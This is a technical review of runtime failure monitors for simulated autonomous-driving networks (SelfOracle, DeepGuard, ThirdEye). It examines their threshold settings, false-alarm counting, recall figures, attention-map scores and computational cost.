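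The match at 5% is also hard to interpret because ε is a share of single-frame errors, while the measured rate is a share of 30-frame windows. If each frame in a window had an independent 5% chance of an alarm, 79% of windows would contain at least one alarm. Smoothing and the similarity of neighbouring frames lower this figure, but not necessarily to 5%.

Two opposite effects could produce the VAE's pattern. Averaging narrows the spread of the scores, while new laps may have slightly higher errors than the training images, which would raise the mean. The curve fitted to single frames has a mean of 0.038 and a standard deviation of 0.010. If the smoothed scores formed a bell curve with a mean of 0.043 and a standard deviation of 0.0076, about 4.5% of them would exceed 0.056 and 0.2% would exceed 0.065. This is only one possible explanation, but it shows that a good match at one value of ε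 doesn't guarantee one at another.

Cai and Koutsoukos's p-values have a stronger guarantee. If the new input and the nominal data are independent draws from the same distribution, ε is an upper limit on the probability of a false alarm, whatever the shape of the distribution. The guarantee also holds under the weaker condition that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that frames from a moving car violate both conditions, but argue that exchangeability is a reasonable approximation within a short window, when frames differ mainly by noise.

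None of these methods limits false alarms outside nominal conditions. On the tracks with altered weather or lighting, the VAE's false positive rate was 12% at ε = 5% and 5% at ε = 1%, because much of the added rain or fog was too mild to cause a failure. Since ε is a share of scores, the number of alarms per hour also depends on how often the monitor produces a score.

For ThirdEye, "nominal" conditions have to include the driving network as well as the weather. Stocco and colleagues set all the thresholds, including the one for the tests with mutants, using laps driven by the healthy DAVE-2. A mutant has different weights, so its attention maps may differ from the healthy network's on every frame, even while it drives safely in sunshine. The 5% target is therefore a poor guide to how often ThirdEye would raise a false alarm when a mutant is driving.

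The choice of ε can also depend on failure data, even though the method is supposed to work without it. Grewal and colleagues tested five levels and reported each monitor at the one where it scored best on their set of failures, which was 1% for SelfOracle and 5% for ThirdEye. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) describes a method that explicitly uses failures to set the threshold. It records a network's uncertainty a few seconds before simulated crashes and before normal driving, then picks the threshold that best separates the two. A designer with only nominal data can't make either comparison and has to choose ε based on how many false alarms are tolerable, without knowing how many failures that choice will miss.

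## What SelfOracle and DeepGuard detected in simulated drives

Stocco and colleagues needed drives that ended in failure to measure how many failures a threshold misses, so they ran three driving networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, in weather that was absent from their training data. Each network drove two laps of each of the simulator's three tracks under each of eight conditions. The 72 drives produced 778,592 images.

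### The 72 drives

One of the eight conditions was sunny, like the training data. Four others each added one of a day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, and the last three combined the day-night cycle with each kind of weather. During the drive, the simulator varied rain from 100 to 10,000 particles per second, fog from 100 to 2,000 and snow from 100 to 800. The weather and the day-night cycle each ran on a 60-second loop, so a car crossed the same bridge sometimes in light rain and sometimes in a downpour.

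All three networks could drive several sunny laps of every track without failing, so the failures in this test came from altered weather or light. When Stocco and colleagues later tested ThirdEye, they also included failures caused by mutated driving networks.

Stocco and colleagues ran the monitors on recorded images after the drives, so no alarm affected them. Their results count warnings rather than prevented crashes.

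### How the windows got their labels

The recordings are cut into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. The last 50 frames before each failure are the reaction period, which represents the time a driver or fallback system would need to react. The 30 frames before that period form the failure window, and an alarm there counts as a correct prediction. The 60 frames after a failure are excluded because the simulator has just put the car back on the road.

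At 10 to 13 frames per second, a correct alarm therefore comes roughly four to eight seconds before the failure. An alarm that starts two seconds before a crash counts as a miss, and one that starts and ends ten seconds before it counts as a false alarm.

These rules also exclude some failures from the test. If a car fails again within 140 frames (11 to 14 seconds), there isn't room for a failure window between the two events. This probably explains why Stocco and colleagues report 765 collisions and road departures, but their results contain only 526 failure windows. The missing failures presumably happened in the worst weather, where an alarm would have been most likely.

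### Recall and false alarms

With ε at 5%, the VAE predicted 405 of the 526 failures and raised 1,027 false alarms. The table compares it with the other reconstructors and the DeepRoad check, using totals for all three driving networks. Except in the last column, the figures are for ε = 5% or for all thresholds combined.

| Scoring method | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | AUC-ROC | Recall at ε = 1% |
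|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 77% | 11.9% | 28% | 0.92 | 56% |
| Simple autoencoder | 72% | 10.6% | 30% | 0.91 | 60% |
| Deep autoencoder | 56% | 6.1% | 30% | 0.91 | 11% |
| LSTM | 10% | 0.7% | 32% | 0.92 | 4% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 4% | 0.5% | 19% | 0.86 | 0% |
| DeepRoad check | 33% | 9.7% | 12% | 0.80 | 21% |

The altered conditions more than doubled the VAE's false positive rate from 4.6% in the sunny drives. The DeepRoad check predicted fewer than half as many failures at a similar false positive rate.

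When ε was lowered to 1%, the VAE raised 408 fewer false alarms but also made 111 fewer correct predictions. Its F1 score barely changed, from 0.414 to 0.409, but F3, which gives misses more weight, fell from 0.66 to 0.52. The simple autoencoder did slightly better than the VAE at this setting.

The results also differ between driving networks. The VAE's recall was 76% for both DAVE-2 and Epoch and 81% for Chauffeur, but its precision was about 33% for the first two and 20% for Chauffeur. Chauffeur had 121 failure windows, against 196 for DAVE-2 and 209 for Epoch, so it apparently handled more of the bad weather. The VAE's score rises in heavy rain whichever network is steering, so a larger share of its alarms is unnecessary when the network is more robust.

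### Good rankings that produced few alarms

The LSTM has one of the highest AUC-ROC values in the table but one of the lowest recalls. This is possible because AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the scores, while recall also depends on the threshold. If every safe window scored 0.03, every failure window scored 0.04 and the threshold were 0.05, the AUC-ROC would be a perfect 1 and the recall would be zero.

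The LSTM's threshold seems to have been too high, since it raised no alarms in the sunny drives, when the target was 5%. A designer could have corrected this without failure data by recording new sunny laps, smoothing the scores as in normal use and lowering the threshold until 5% of the windows exceeded it. That might have made the LSTM a competitive monitor, but Stocco and colleagues report only the two settings of ε.

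The convolutional autoencoder raised an alarm in 2.2% of the sunny windows but only 0.5% of the safe windows with altered weather or light, so its highest errors were more common in sunshine. Perhaps fog and darkness hide texture and leave an image that is easier to reconstruct. Lowering the alarm threshold to improve recall would also add alarms in ordinary driving. The AUC-ROC of 0.86 does not reflect the alarms in sunny windows if it, like the recall and precision figures, compares failure windows only with safe windows from the altered drives.

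### Alarms that stayed on

Stocco and colleagues don't count a false alarm that directly follows another. Judging by the number of safe windows, their counts seem to leave out very many false alarms.

The convolutional autoencoder raised no false alarms in the altered drives with ε at 1%, so its 16,242 safe windows should be the full set. The VAE's results with ε at 5% include only 8,649 safe windows. If the missing 7,593 are repeated false alarms, the VAE's alarm was on in 8,620 of the 16,242 safe windows, or 53%. The published 12% would then be the rate at which new false alarms began, not the share of safe driving with the alarm on.

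The same calculation gives 54% for DAVE-2, 48% for Epoch and 55% for Chauffeur. These shares are similar even though the networks failed at different rates, as one would expect from a score based only on the image.

This makes the 77% recall less impressive. An alarm unrelated to failures but on 53% of the time would also be on in about 53% of the failure windows. SelfOracle did better than that, but by much less than a comparison with the 12% suggests. The published AUC-ROC of 0.92 presumably omits the repeats too. With every window counted, the VAE would have 77% recall at a false positive rate of 53%, and 56% recall at 31%. The area under an ROC curve through those two points is at most about 0.81.

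A more recent experiment shows how far lenient counting can raise recall. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested a monitor modelled on SelfOracle with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Their autoencoder reconstructs messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules, instead of camera images. They trained it on collision-free frames and set its threshold to target a false positive rate of 5% per frame.

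In 75 simulated highway runs, the autoencoder raised at least one alarm in 24 of the 25 that ended in a collision, a recall of 96%. But its reported precision was 32.4%, which means it also raised an alarm in all 50 safe runs. It flagged only 11% of the individual frames in the last three seconds before a collision. At an unprotected intersection, it flagged 83% of the collision runs and 23% of those frames, and its precision implies that it also raised an alarm in 32 of the 33 safe runs.

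Cheng and colleagues warn that sporadic false alarms inflate recall when a single alarm anywhere in a run counts as a detection. Frame-level recall can understate a monitor's usefulness, since a driver may need only one warning. A compromise, requiring three consecutive alarm frames, reduced the highway figure from 96% to 72%. SelfOracle's three-second windows are much stricter than whole runs, and its autoencoder works on different data, so these numbers don't apply to it. But they show that a reconstruction-based monitor can appear to predict almost every crash while hardly distinguishing crashes from safe driving.

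### The claim of six seconds' warning

The SelfOracle abstract states that the monitor can predict 77% of misbehaviours up to six seconds in advance, which combines results from two analyses. The 77% comes from the test with a 50-frame reaction period. For the six seconds, Stocco and colleagues varied the length of the reaction period and found that the AUC-PRC declined only slightly, even with 60 frames between the window and the failure.

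The researchers expected prediction to become harder further ahead of the failure and were surprised that performance did not drop. They attribute this to the altered tracks always containing a fairly high level of anomaly, so signs of trouble are present long before the car fails. They say the result "must be taken with care" because the injected anomalies increase continuously and smoothly by design.

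A high score six seconds before a crash could be a response to rain alone. The weather loop lasts 60 seconds, and if the rain takes half of that to build up, its strength changes by at most a fifth of its range in six seconds. A window six seconds before a crash therefore shows nearly the same weather as the crash itself. An autoencoder that responds only to the amount of rain would give both a high score, so it would seem to warn of the crash early when it had only detected the rain.

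The false alarms fit this reading. At the published frame rate, the altered drives last between 14 and 18 hours, so 1,027 false alarms amount to about one per minute, which matches the length of the weather loop. With the repeats included, an average false alarm lasted about eight windows, or 20 to 25 seconds. A monitor that switched on each time the weather approached its peak and off again afterwards would produce this pattern. The match could be a coincidence, and only plotting the scores against the weather would show whether it is.

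A similar problem appeared in tests on recorded real driving. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained monitors for VAD, an end-to-end network that plans the car's path. One task was to predict when the planned direction would differ by more than 10° from the human driver's. Several monitors scored above 0.9 in AUC-ROC, but the driving command alone, such as an instruction to turn, reached 0.795. On strongly curved paths, where these errors were most common, every monitor performed close to chance. The monitors scored high mostly because they could distinguish turns from straight driving, which didn't require recognising a bad turn.

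Heavy weather may play the same role in the SelfOracle drives as turning does in this example. The comparison applies only to how the monitors were scored, because these monitors learned from labelled errors and the planned paths never steered a car. Advani and colleagues also tested a novelty score, which is closer to SelfOracle's idea. It measured how unusual VAD's internal image features were compared with those from training, and it predicted large planning errors or collisions no better than chance (AUC-ROC 0.50). Novelty was more useful with LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps, where it predicted inaccurate maps with an AUC-ROC between 0.64 and 0.73. Whether unusual input signals an error therefore seems to depend on the task.

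Two checks could distinguish failure prediction from weather detection in the Udacity drives. One would compare failure windows only with safe windows at the same strength of rain or fog. The other would compare SelfOracle with a trivial monitor that uses only the simulator's particle rate and the time of day. The SelfOracle paper includes neither check, and its one outside baseline, DeepRoad, scores how unusual the image is, as SelfOracle does.

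SelfOracle's results are fairly good evidence that reconstruction error can detect bad weather, but much weaker evidence that it can pick out the moment in a snowy drive when the car is about to fail. Detecting bad weather could still be valuable. If a driving network has never trained in snow, a person may want to take over whenever it snows heavily, whether or not a crash is imminent.

### DeepGuard: acting on the alarm

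*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021), from a separate group at Chungbuk National University in South Korea, describes a similar monitor connected to the car's controls. The group recorded 120,624 sunny images on the same three tracks and trained three reconstructors on them: a VAE, a deep autoencoder and a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore a clean image from a corrupted copy. DeepGuard follows SelfOracle's error formula, smoothing and Gamma threshold, with ε set to 5%.

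What DeepGuard adds is a response that becomes stronger as the reconstruction error rises:

| Reconstruction error | Response |
|---|---|
| 0.050 to 0.055 | Wait for the driving network to recover by itself |
| 0.055 to 0.059 | Warn the human driver that the car may leave its lane |
| 0.059 to 0.069 | Reduce speed as well |
| 0.069 or more | Brake to a stop, switch off autonomous mode and hand over to the driver |

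Hussain and colleagues justify these limits with their simulator observations. The mildest responses were usually enough below 0.059, and most collisions happened above 0.069. The limits therefore depend on examples of failure, unlike SelfOracle's threshold. They are also fixed, so they might not suit another autoencoder.

The evaluation used 650,866 images from the same three driving networks. The next table compares the two VAEs at ε = 5%. The last column gives the share of predicted failures that DeepGuard's responses prevented, according to Hussain and colleagues.

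| Driving network | SelfOracle recall | DeepGuard recall | SelfOracle AUC-PRC | DeepGuard AUC-PRC | Prevented by DeepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 76% | 84% | 0.354 | 0.356 | 88% |
| Epoch | 76% | 80% | 0.391 | 0.425 | 89% |
| Chauffeur | 81% | 94% | 0.242 | 0.245 | 91% |

Hussain and colleagues conclude that DeepGuard outperforms SelfOracle, comparing its recall of 93% with SelfOracle's 77%. But the 93% is for Chauffeur alone, while the 77% is for all three networks. Across all three, DeepGuard's VAE predicted 511 of 607 failures, or 84%. Its false positive rate was 12%, the same as SelfOracle's, and its precision was 35%.

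Even the gap between 84% and 77% recall may not mean much. The SelfOracle counts in the DeepGuard comparison are identical to those in the SelfOracle paper, so the two monitors did not process the same drives. Hussain and colleagues had trained their own driving networks, which failed at different times and in different numbers. The AUC-PRC, which covers all thresholds, is almost identical for the two monitors on DAVE-2 and Chauffeur and shows a clear improvement only on Epoch. Much of the higher recall could therefore come from where the threshold happened to fall.

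The prevention rates apply only to failures that the monitor predicted. Multiplying them by the recall suggests that DeepGuard prevented about three-quarters of all failures. This estimate is uncertain because nobody can observe a crash that braking averted. Checking it would require repeating each drive in identical weather with the responses switched off and counting the crashes. Hussain and colleagues don't describe such a comparison or explain how they identified a prevented failure.

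Moreover, a car that stops on an empty track will almost certainly not leave the road. But DeepGuard's VAE raised 963 false alarms, nearly two for every correct one, and the paper doesn't report how many triggered each response. Some would only have displayed a warning, while others may have stopped the car in weather it could handle, which would be dangerous in traffic.

Hussain and colleagues also criticise SelfOracle for starting its "healing" only after a misbehaviour. They seem to have misunderstood the window labels. The 60-frame healing period only excludes frames from the scoring while the car gets back on the road after a failure. SelfOracle's alarm is meant to trigger a countermeasure before the misbehaviour, and the 50-frame reaction period leaves time for it. DeepGuard does go further by carrying out such countermeasures in the simulator, whereas the SelfOracle experiment stopped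 at the alarm.

DeepGuard provides some independent support for SelfOracle, since Hussain and colleagues trained their own networks and got similar recall and false positive rates. But they used the simulator that Stocco and colleagues had modified, with the same tracks, weather effects and collision detector. If failures were easier for SelfOracle to predict because the weather worsened gradually, DeepGuard probably had the same advantage. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few tracks and driving networks. They expect more failures in city driving, which they leave to future work.

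## Attention maps: how ThirdEye scores the driving network, and what its tests found

An attention map comes from the driving network itself, so it can differ between a healthy network and a faulty one, while SelfOracle's score for a sunny frame would be the same for both. To use that difference, a monitor has to reduce the map's thousands of values to a single score.

### Learning to predict steering errors from maps

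Three years before ThirdEye, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to predict steering errors from attention maps, which they call saliency maps. They trained a version of PilotNet, Nvidia's steering network, on 54,000 greyscale images from one front camera. They made a map for each image with VisualBackProp, a method designed for this network. It averages the outputs of each convolutional layer and multiplies the averages layer by layer, so the bright areas show what those layers respond to.

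A second network with the same architecture received only the map and learned to predict how far PilotNet's steering angle would be from the correct one. Mohseni and colleagues used a weakly trained PilotNet because an accurate one would have made few errors for the second network to learn from. They also had to start the second network with PilotNet's convolutional layers, possibly because the maps contain less information than the images.

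They counted any steering error above 5° as unsafe and measured what share of the unsafe cases the second network caught. For comparison, they trained it on camera images instead of maps.

| Steering-wheel angle | Caught from saliency maps | Caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped a lot in gentle driving and not at all in the sharpest turns. PilotNet had no navigation data and steered worst at junctions and on sharp turns, so the second network may have caught many of those errors just by recognising a sharp turn, which it could do with either kind of input. Mohseni and colleagues don't report false alarms, so part of the 42% could come from the second network predicting large errors too often. But its predictions were closer to the true error on average when it used maps, which suggests the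 maps contain some useful information about the driving network's mistakes.

Unlike ThirdEye, this method needs a correct steering angle for every training image. It also predicts single steering errors rather than failures of the whole car.

### The gradient of the steering angle

ThirdEye's attention map is a gradient. If f(x) is the steering angle for an image x, the map's value at column i and row j of colour channel c is:

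h[c][i, j] = ∂f(x) / ∂x[c][i, j]

This is the change in steering per unit change in one pixel value, with the rest of the image held constant. If it is 2° per unit, raising that pixel value by 0.01 turns the steering about 0.02° to the right. If it is negative, raising the pixel value turns the steering to the left. DAVE-2's input contains 39,600 numbers, so the full gradient also contains 39,600 numbers.

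Training a network involves a similar calculation, called backpropagation, which finds how the error changes with each weight. ThirdEye carries the calculation back to the pixels without changing the weights, so engineers don't have to modify or retrain the driving network.

The gradient can change sharply between two images that look the same to a person. ThirdEye therefore uses SmoothGrad, an algorithm that averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image:

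ĥ(x) = (1/n) · Σ h(x + noise)

Stocco and colleagues set n to 20 and the noise level to 20%. They chose SmoothGrad partly because it works with networks that output a number, whereas GradCAM, another popular method, explains classifiers.

ThirdEye's SmoothGrad code comes from tf_keras_vis, a library for visualising neural networks. In this library, a noise level of 20% means the noise has a standard deviation of 20% of the image's brightness range. In an image with values from 0 to 1, about a third of the values shift by more than 0.2. ThirdEye therefore measures how the network responds to grainy images of the road, which the network may never have seen in training.

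Averaging 20 copies reduces the random variation to about 22% of a single copy's. FIU's *Course Home Page*, from a class that covered the SmoothGrad paper, reports that returns diminish beyond 50 copies. ThirdEye's maps are therefore probably a little noisier than they could be, but take less computation.

### The average of the map

ThirdEye has three ways of turning a map into a score. The simplest, the heatmap average (HA), is the mean of all the values:

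HA = (1 / WHC) · Σ h[c][i, j]

As before, W, H and C are the width, height and number of channels. Stocco and colleagues expect a map from normal driving to have high values concentrated on a few regions, such as the lanes. They expect attention before a failure to be more scattered, with lower values.

That explanation doesn't fit the alarm rule. If the values drop before a failure, their average should drop too, but ThirdEye raises an alarm when the score is above the threshold. The paper's introduction describes detection as a decrease in the confidence scores, but in its account of the experiments, a high score triggers the alarm.

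The missing step may be in the software, tf_keras_vis, which by default rescales every map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The two invented 100-pixel maps below show how much this rescaling matters.

| Map | Average before rescaling | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated: 10 pixels at 5, the rest at 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Scattered: 40 pixels at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

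The scattered map has the lower average before rescaling but the higher average afterwards. If ThirdEye kept the default rescaling, HA measures how widely attention is spread relative to its peak, and a high score is the right warning sign. The test results are consistent with this, since HA predicted most failures when high scores triggered the alarm.

Rescaling also discards how strongly the network reacts overall, so a network that barely reacts to anything in the image would get the same map as one that reacts ten times as strongly in the same places. Because the highest value sets the scale, one extreme pixel can push the average down.

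The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* explains that a plain gradient map has both negative and positive values. If brightening the left lane marking steers the car right and brightening the right one steers it left, the two gradients could cancel in the average, leaving HA near zero even though both markings affect the steering. The library avoids this by taking the absolute value of each gradient before averaging over the noisy copies.

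The tf_keras_vis documentation lists rescaling among the default settings, but the ThirdEye paper specifies only the noise level and the number of copies. The paper's formulas add up colour channels, while the library by default keeps only the largest channel value at each pixel, which suggests that ThirdEye used different settings. It seems certain that ThirdEye used absolute values, since Stocco and colleagues report strictly positive scores and averages of signed gradients would not always be positive.

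### The change between maps

The heatmap derivative (HD) compares the maps of two consecutive frames. The idea is that attention that keeps changing could be a sign of low confidence. The paper gives this formula:

HD = (1 / WHC) · Σ (hₜ[c][i, j] − hₜ₋₁[c][i, j])

Taken literally, the HD formula averages the signed pixel differences between two frames, so it equals the current frame's HA minus the previous frame's HA. It therefore can't detect attention that only moves. If a bright spot jumps from the road to the sky, the decrease in one place cancels the increase in the other and the score is zero.

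The printed formula also conflicts with the positive scores. Over a lap, these differences add up to the last frame's HA minus the first frame's. That total should be close to zero if the car finishes where it started, so some scores must be negative unless HA hardly changes. A Gamma distribution doesn't allow negative values. Stocco and colleagues print the same signed formula in their conference slides, so it is probably not a typo in the paper, but the program presumably calculates something else.

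The natural candidate is the average of the absolute pixel differences, |hₜ − hₜ₋₁|. If a spot of brightness 1 jumps to another place in a map of 100 pixels, two pixels change by 1 each and the score is 0.02. Taking the absolute value after averaging would also avoid negative scores, but the jumping spot would still score zero. The library's defaults don't show which version ThirdEye uses, because the library produces one map at a time and ThirdEye's own scripts compare them.

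With absolute differences, HD would measure random variation in the maps as well as changes in attention. The library draws new noise for every image, so even two identical frames would produce slightly different maps. With 20 copies, the random difference between the two maps is about a third as large as the variation between single noisy copies, since √(2/20) is 0.32. The score would therefore rise when the network's gradient is unstable, even if the view stays the same. That could be a useful sign of trouble, though Stocco and colleagues justify HD only by changes over time.

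### The error in redrawing the map

The third score, the heatmap reconstruction loss (HRL), applies SelfOracle's method to attention maps by measuring the reconstruction error of a VAE trained on maps from nominal driving. It should rise whenever a map differs from the nominal ones in a way the VAE can't reproduce, whether or not attention has become weaker, stronger or more scattered.

The VAE's code has only two numbers, so it can represent little more than, say, the direction and sharpness of a bend. The SelfOracle VAE in the ThirdEye experiments also has a two-number code and uses the same error measure. HRL and SelfOracle therefore differ mainly in what they reconstruct, so comparing them is the best-controlled test of whether the map is a better signal than the image.

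### Weather and mutants

Stocco and colleagues tested all three scores on 71 one-lap drives in the Udacity simulator, divided into three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Drives | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Severe weather | 21 | Darkness, rain, snow or fog, alone or combined, with a darkened sky |
| Milder weather | 30 | Rain, snow or fog at ten strengths each, under the original sunny sky |
| Mutants | 20 | A faulty copy of DAVE-2 drove in sunshine |

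The severe drives came from the published SelfOracle data, and the same trained DAVE-2 drove in both weather benchmarks. The thresholds were set using three more laps that the healthy DAVE-2 drove in sunshine.

The drives contained 349 failures, 66% of them by mutants. The mutants drove very poorly, with about 230 failures in 20 laps, or 11 to 12 per lap. The weather drives had 119 failures in 51 laps, or about two per lap.

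The guide to ThirdEye's published code, *ASE 2022* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022), names 18 mutants, two fewer than the paper. Eight have a different activation function, the formula that shapes a layer's output. Four have a different dropout rate, the share of units switched off at random during training. Three have an extra penalty on large weights, two learned from partly wrong labels, and one has a different loss function. Only the two with wrong labels have faulty data, so the benchmark mostly tests ThirdEye on bad design and training settings. None of the 18 names describes a gap in the training data, such as too few sharp bends, though that fault is at least as plausible in a real car.

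For each failure, the researchers checked whether the monitor raised an alarm in a one-second window placed one, two or three seconds beforehand. They ran SelfOracle on the same drives.

### How many failures each score predicted

The table gives recall and precision, averaged over the three warning times. Each monitor used the highest score in the window and a 5% target false alarm rate.

| Benchmark | HA | HD | HRL | SelfOracle |
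|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather: recall | 90% | 100% | 89% | 87% |
| Severe weather: precision | 39% | 30% | 27% | 23% |
| Milder weather: recall | 78% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Milder weather: precision | 44% | 34% | 34% | 23% |
| Mutants: recall | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| Mutants: precision | 82% | 69% | 69% | 48% |
| Average: recall | 89% | 99% | 96% | 86% |
| Average: precision | 55% | 44% | 44% | 31% |

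The attention map helped most with the mutants, as expected, since it comes from the driving network. HRL and SelfOracle had nearly the same recall in both kinds of bad weather. On the mutants, however, HRL predicted every failure, while SelfOracle predicted about three-quarters of them. In milder weather, SelfOracle predicted slightly more failures than HD.

HD and HRL have the best F3 scores, at 85% each, followed by HA at 83%. This ranking depends on how strongly F3 favours recall. F1 weights precision and recall equally, and when calculated from the average figures it is 68% for HA, 61% for HD and 60% for HRL. HA would therefore be the better choice where false alarms are as bad as misses.

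The paper's headline claims use the longest warning time, three seconds. At that range, HD predicted 98% of failures on average and SelfOracle 75%, which gives the claimed 30% increase. On the mutants, HD predicted 100% and SelfOracle 54%, an 85% increase. The overall averages weight each benchmark equally, but the mutants caused two-thirds of the failures, so weighting by failures would widen ThirdEye's lead.

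### SelfOracle's F3 score in severe weather

One number in the results doesn't follow from the figures beside it. In severe weather, SelfOracle has a precision of 23% and a recall of 87%, but the paper gives its F3 as 33%. The formula gives:

F3 = (10 · 0.23 · 0.87) / (9 · 0.23 + 0.87) = 2.00 / 2.94 = 0.68

The next table repeats the calculation for HD and SelfOracle on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | HD, as printed | HD, recomputed | SelfOracle, as printed | SelfOracle, recomputed |
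|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather | 80% | 81% | 33% | 68% |
| Milder weather | 80% | 81% | 69% | 74% |
| Mutants | 96% | 96% | 69% | 70% |
| Average | 85% | 86% | 57% | 71% |

Averaging may explain part of the gap. If Stocco and colleagues calculated F3 for each drive or weather condition and then took the mean, that mean can be lower than the F3 of the average precision and recall. This could account for the five-point difference in milder weather. But SelfOracle's precision would probably have to be almost perfect on a few drives and only two or three per cent on the rest for averaging to bring 68% down to 33%.

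Two other details don't fit this explanation. For HRL in severe weather, the printed F3 is 79%, higher than the recomputed 72%, but averaging over the same drives can only lower the score. SelfOracle's printed severe-weather scores at one, two and three seconds are 33%, 32% and 33% whether it uses the highest error in a window or the mean, even though its recall is 90%, 92% and 77% with the highest error and 79%, 68% and 68% with the mean.

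The paper reports that HD's F3 is 142% higher than SelfOracle's in severe weather and 49% higher overall, but with the recomputed scores the gains are 19% and 22%. The statistical test that found a large difference between HD and SelfOracle also used F3 scores, so the discrepancy may affect its result. ThirdEye still scores higher than SelfOracle after the recomputation, and the recall comparison doesn't depend on F3.

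### The missed bend

Stocco and colleagues illustrate the difference between the monitors with a mutant driving in sunshine. At a right-hand bend, it drives straight off the road. HD spikes above its threshold a few seconds before this happens. SelfOracle's error crosses its threshold only once the car is off the road, where the camera view no longer resembles the training images.

However, the example is not typical of SelfOracle's results one second before a failure. Using the highest error in each window, SelfOracle predicted 97% of the mutants' failures one second ahead, 70% two seconds ahead and 54% three seconds ahead. The car covers about 13 metres per second, so one second before a failure it may already be pointing at the verge, and the view is starting to look wrong. Warnings from the image alone seem to come late when the road is familiar. With the mean error, recall dropped from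 59% at one second to 9% at two and 3% at three, so the earlier signs must have been very brief.

HD's recall on the mutants stayed at 99% or 100% at all three distances. Stocco and colleagues explain that mutants always have a fairly high level of internal uncertainty, which eventually causes a failure. But if the uncertainty is always high, a high score identifies a bad network but doesn't predict when it will fail. In the example, the score does spike near the bend, which is evidence that HD can sometimes identify when the network will fail, though this is only one of 349 failures and was chosen as an illustration.

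### Where the false alarms came from

Telling whether the alarm was on all the time requires knowing how often it sounded while a mutant was driving safely. The precision figures should show this, but the paper gives two conflicting accounts of whether the false alarms come from nominal or anomalous drives. The second account is meant to explain why precision is below the 95% the paper expects in nominal conditions.

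That expectation confuses the false alarm rate with precision, the share of alarms that are right. A 5% target means that 95% of nominal windows should raise no alarm. On a sunny lap without failures, every alarm is false, so precision is zero.

The published figures give a clue to which description is correct. If a monitor has precision P and recall R on N failures, it raised N · R · (1 − P) / P false alarms. Dividing by the number of laps gives these estimates:

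| Monitor | False alarms per lap, bad weather | False alarms per lap, mutants in sunshine |
|---|---|---|
| HA | 2.3 to 3.3 | 2.5 |
| HD | 4.3 to 5.4 | 5.2 |
| HRL | 4.4 to 5.6 | 5.2 |
| SelfOracle | 6.8 to 7.7 | 9.2 |

The weather figures are ranges because the paper doesn't report how many of the 119 weather failures occurred in the severe drives and how many in the milder ones. The estimates are rough because the published precision and recall may be averages over drives.

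Each monitor has similar false alarm counts in both columns. This would be surprising for SelfOracle if the false alarms came from the test drives, because altered conditions more than doubled its false positive rate in its original test. The similarity is easier to explain if the false alarms in both columns come from sunny laps with the healthy DAVE-2.

The only such laps in the evaluation are the three used to set the thresholds. On those laps the false alarm rate should be close to 5% by design, so precision would depend mostly on how many failures a benchmark contains. That would explain why every monitor is about twice as precise on the mutants, which failed about five times as often per lap. HA's precision might then be higher only because its Gamma curve happened to put the threshold a little too high.

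If this reading is right, a designer can't use the 44% precision to estimate how often HD would disturb a driver in harmless drizzle. The milder drives, which include rain, snow and fog at 10% strength, would have been well suited to measuring this.

### A healthy network as the reference

If the false alarms come from laps by the healthy network, the 100% recall on the mutants is also open to doubt, because a monitor whose alarm stayed on throughout every mutant's lap would score the same recall without adding any false alarms. Such a monitor would also produce the flat recall over three seconds, although the missed bend suggests that at least one mutant's score was not always high.

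The mutant test also sets ThirdEye's threshold using a healthy copy of the network, which a designer who has trained a faulty network by mistake would not have. That designer would collect the nominal maps from laps driven by the faulty network. If that network's attention is always scattered or unstable, the threshold would be higher and the alarm would sound less often. For HRL, the VAE would also learn to reconstruct the faulty network's maps.

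SelfOracle's autoencoder and threshold don't depend on which network is steering, so it gets no such advantage from the healthy DAVE-2. A fairer comparison would set a separate threshold for each mutant from stretches of road it drove safely, then count the false alarms on other safe stretches. If the mutants' laps were as long as those Grewal and colleagues recorded, the mutants failed about once every 30 seconds, so each would have to drive several laps to provide enough safe windows.

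## Running cost, and what access to the network's internals adds

A monitor in a moving car has to keep up with the camera. The Udacity simulator delivers 10 to 13 frames per second, which leaves 77 to 100 milliseconds to process each frame. A camera running at 30 frames per second would leave 33 milliseconds.

### The work for one frame

SelfOracle passes the image through its autoencoder once and computes a reconstruction error. ThirdEye computes gradients for 20 noisy copies of the image, which takes 20 forward passes through the driving network and 20 backward passes to the pixels. Each backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, because ThirdEye doesn't compute gradients for the weights, so one attention map takes roughly as much arithmetic as 40 forward passes. Averaging the map (HA) or comparing it with the previous one (HD) adds almost nothing, while HRL adds an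 autoencoder pass.

In the SelfOracle paper, Stocco and colleagues measured about 3 ms per prediction for their autoencoders and about 45 ms for their version of the DeepRoad check. They trained the driving networks on a machine with an Intel i9 processor and an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, but don't say whether they ran the timings on it.

Both times fit within the simulator's frame interval, but DeepRoad's grows with its reference set, which held 3,000 images in this test. Using all 124,638 training images would multiply the comparisons by about 42. If the whole 45 ms grew in proportion, one prediction would take 1.9 seconds. The true figure would probably be lower, since the pass through the VGG19 network takes the same time regardless of how many images are stored. An autoencoder of a given size takes the same time per prediction however many images it was trained on.

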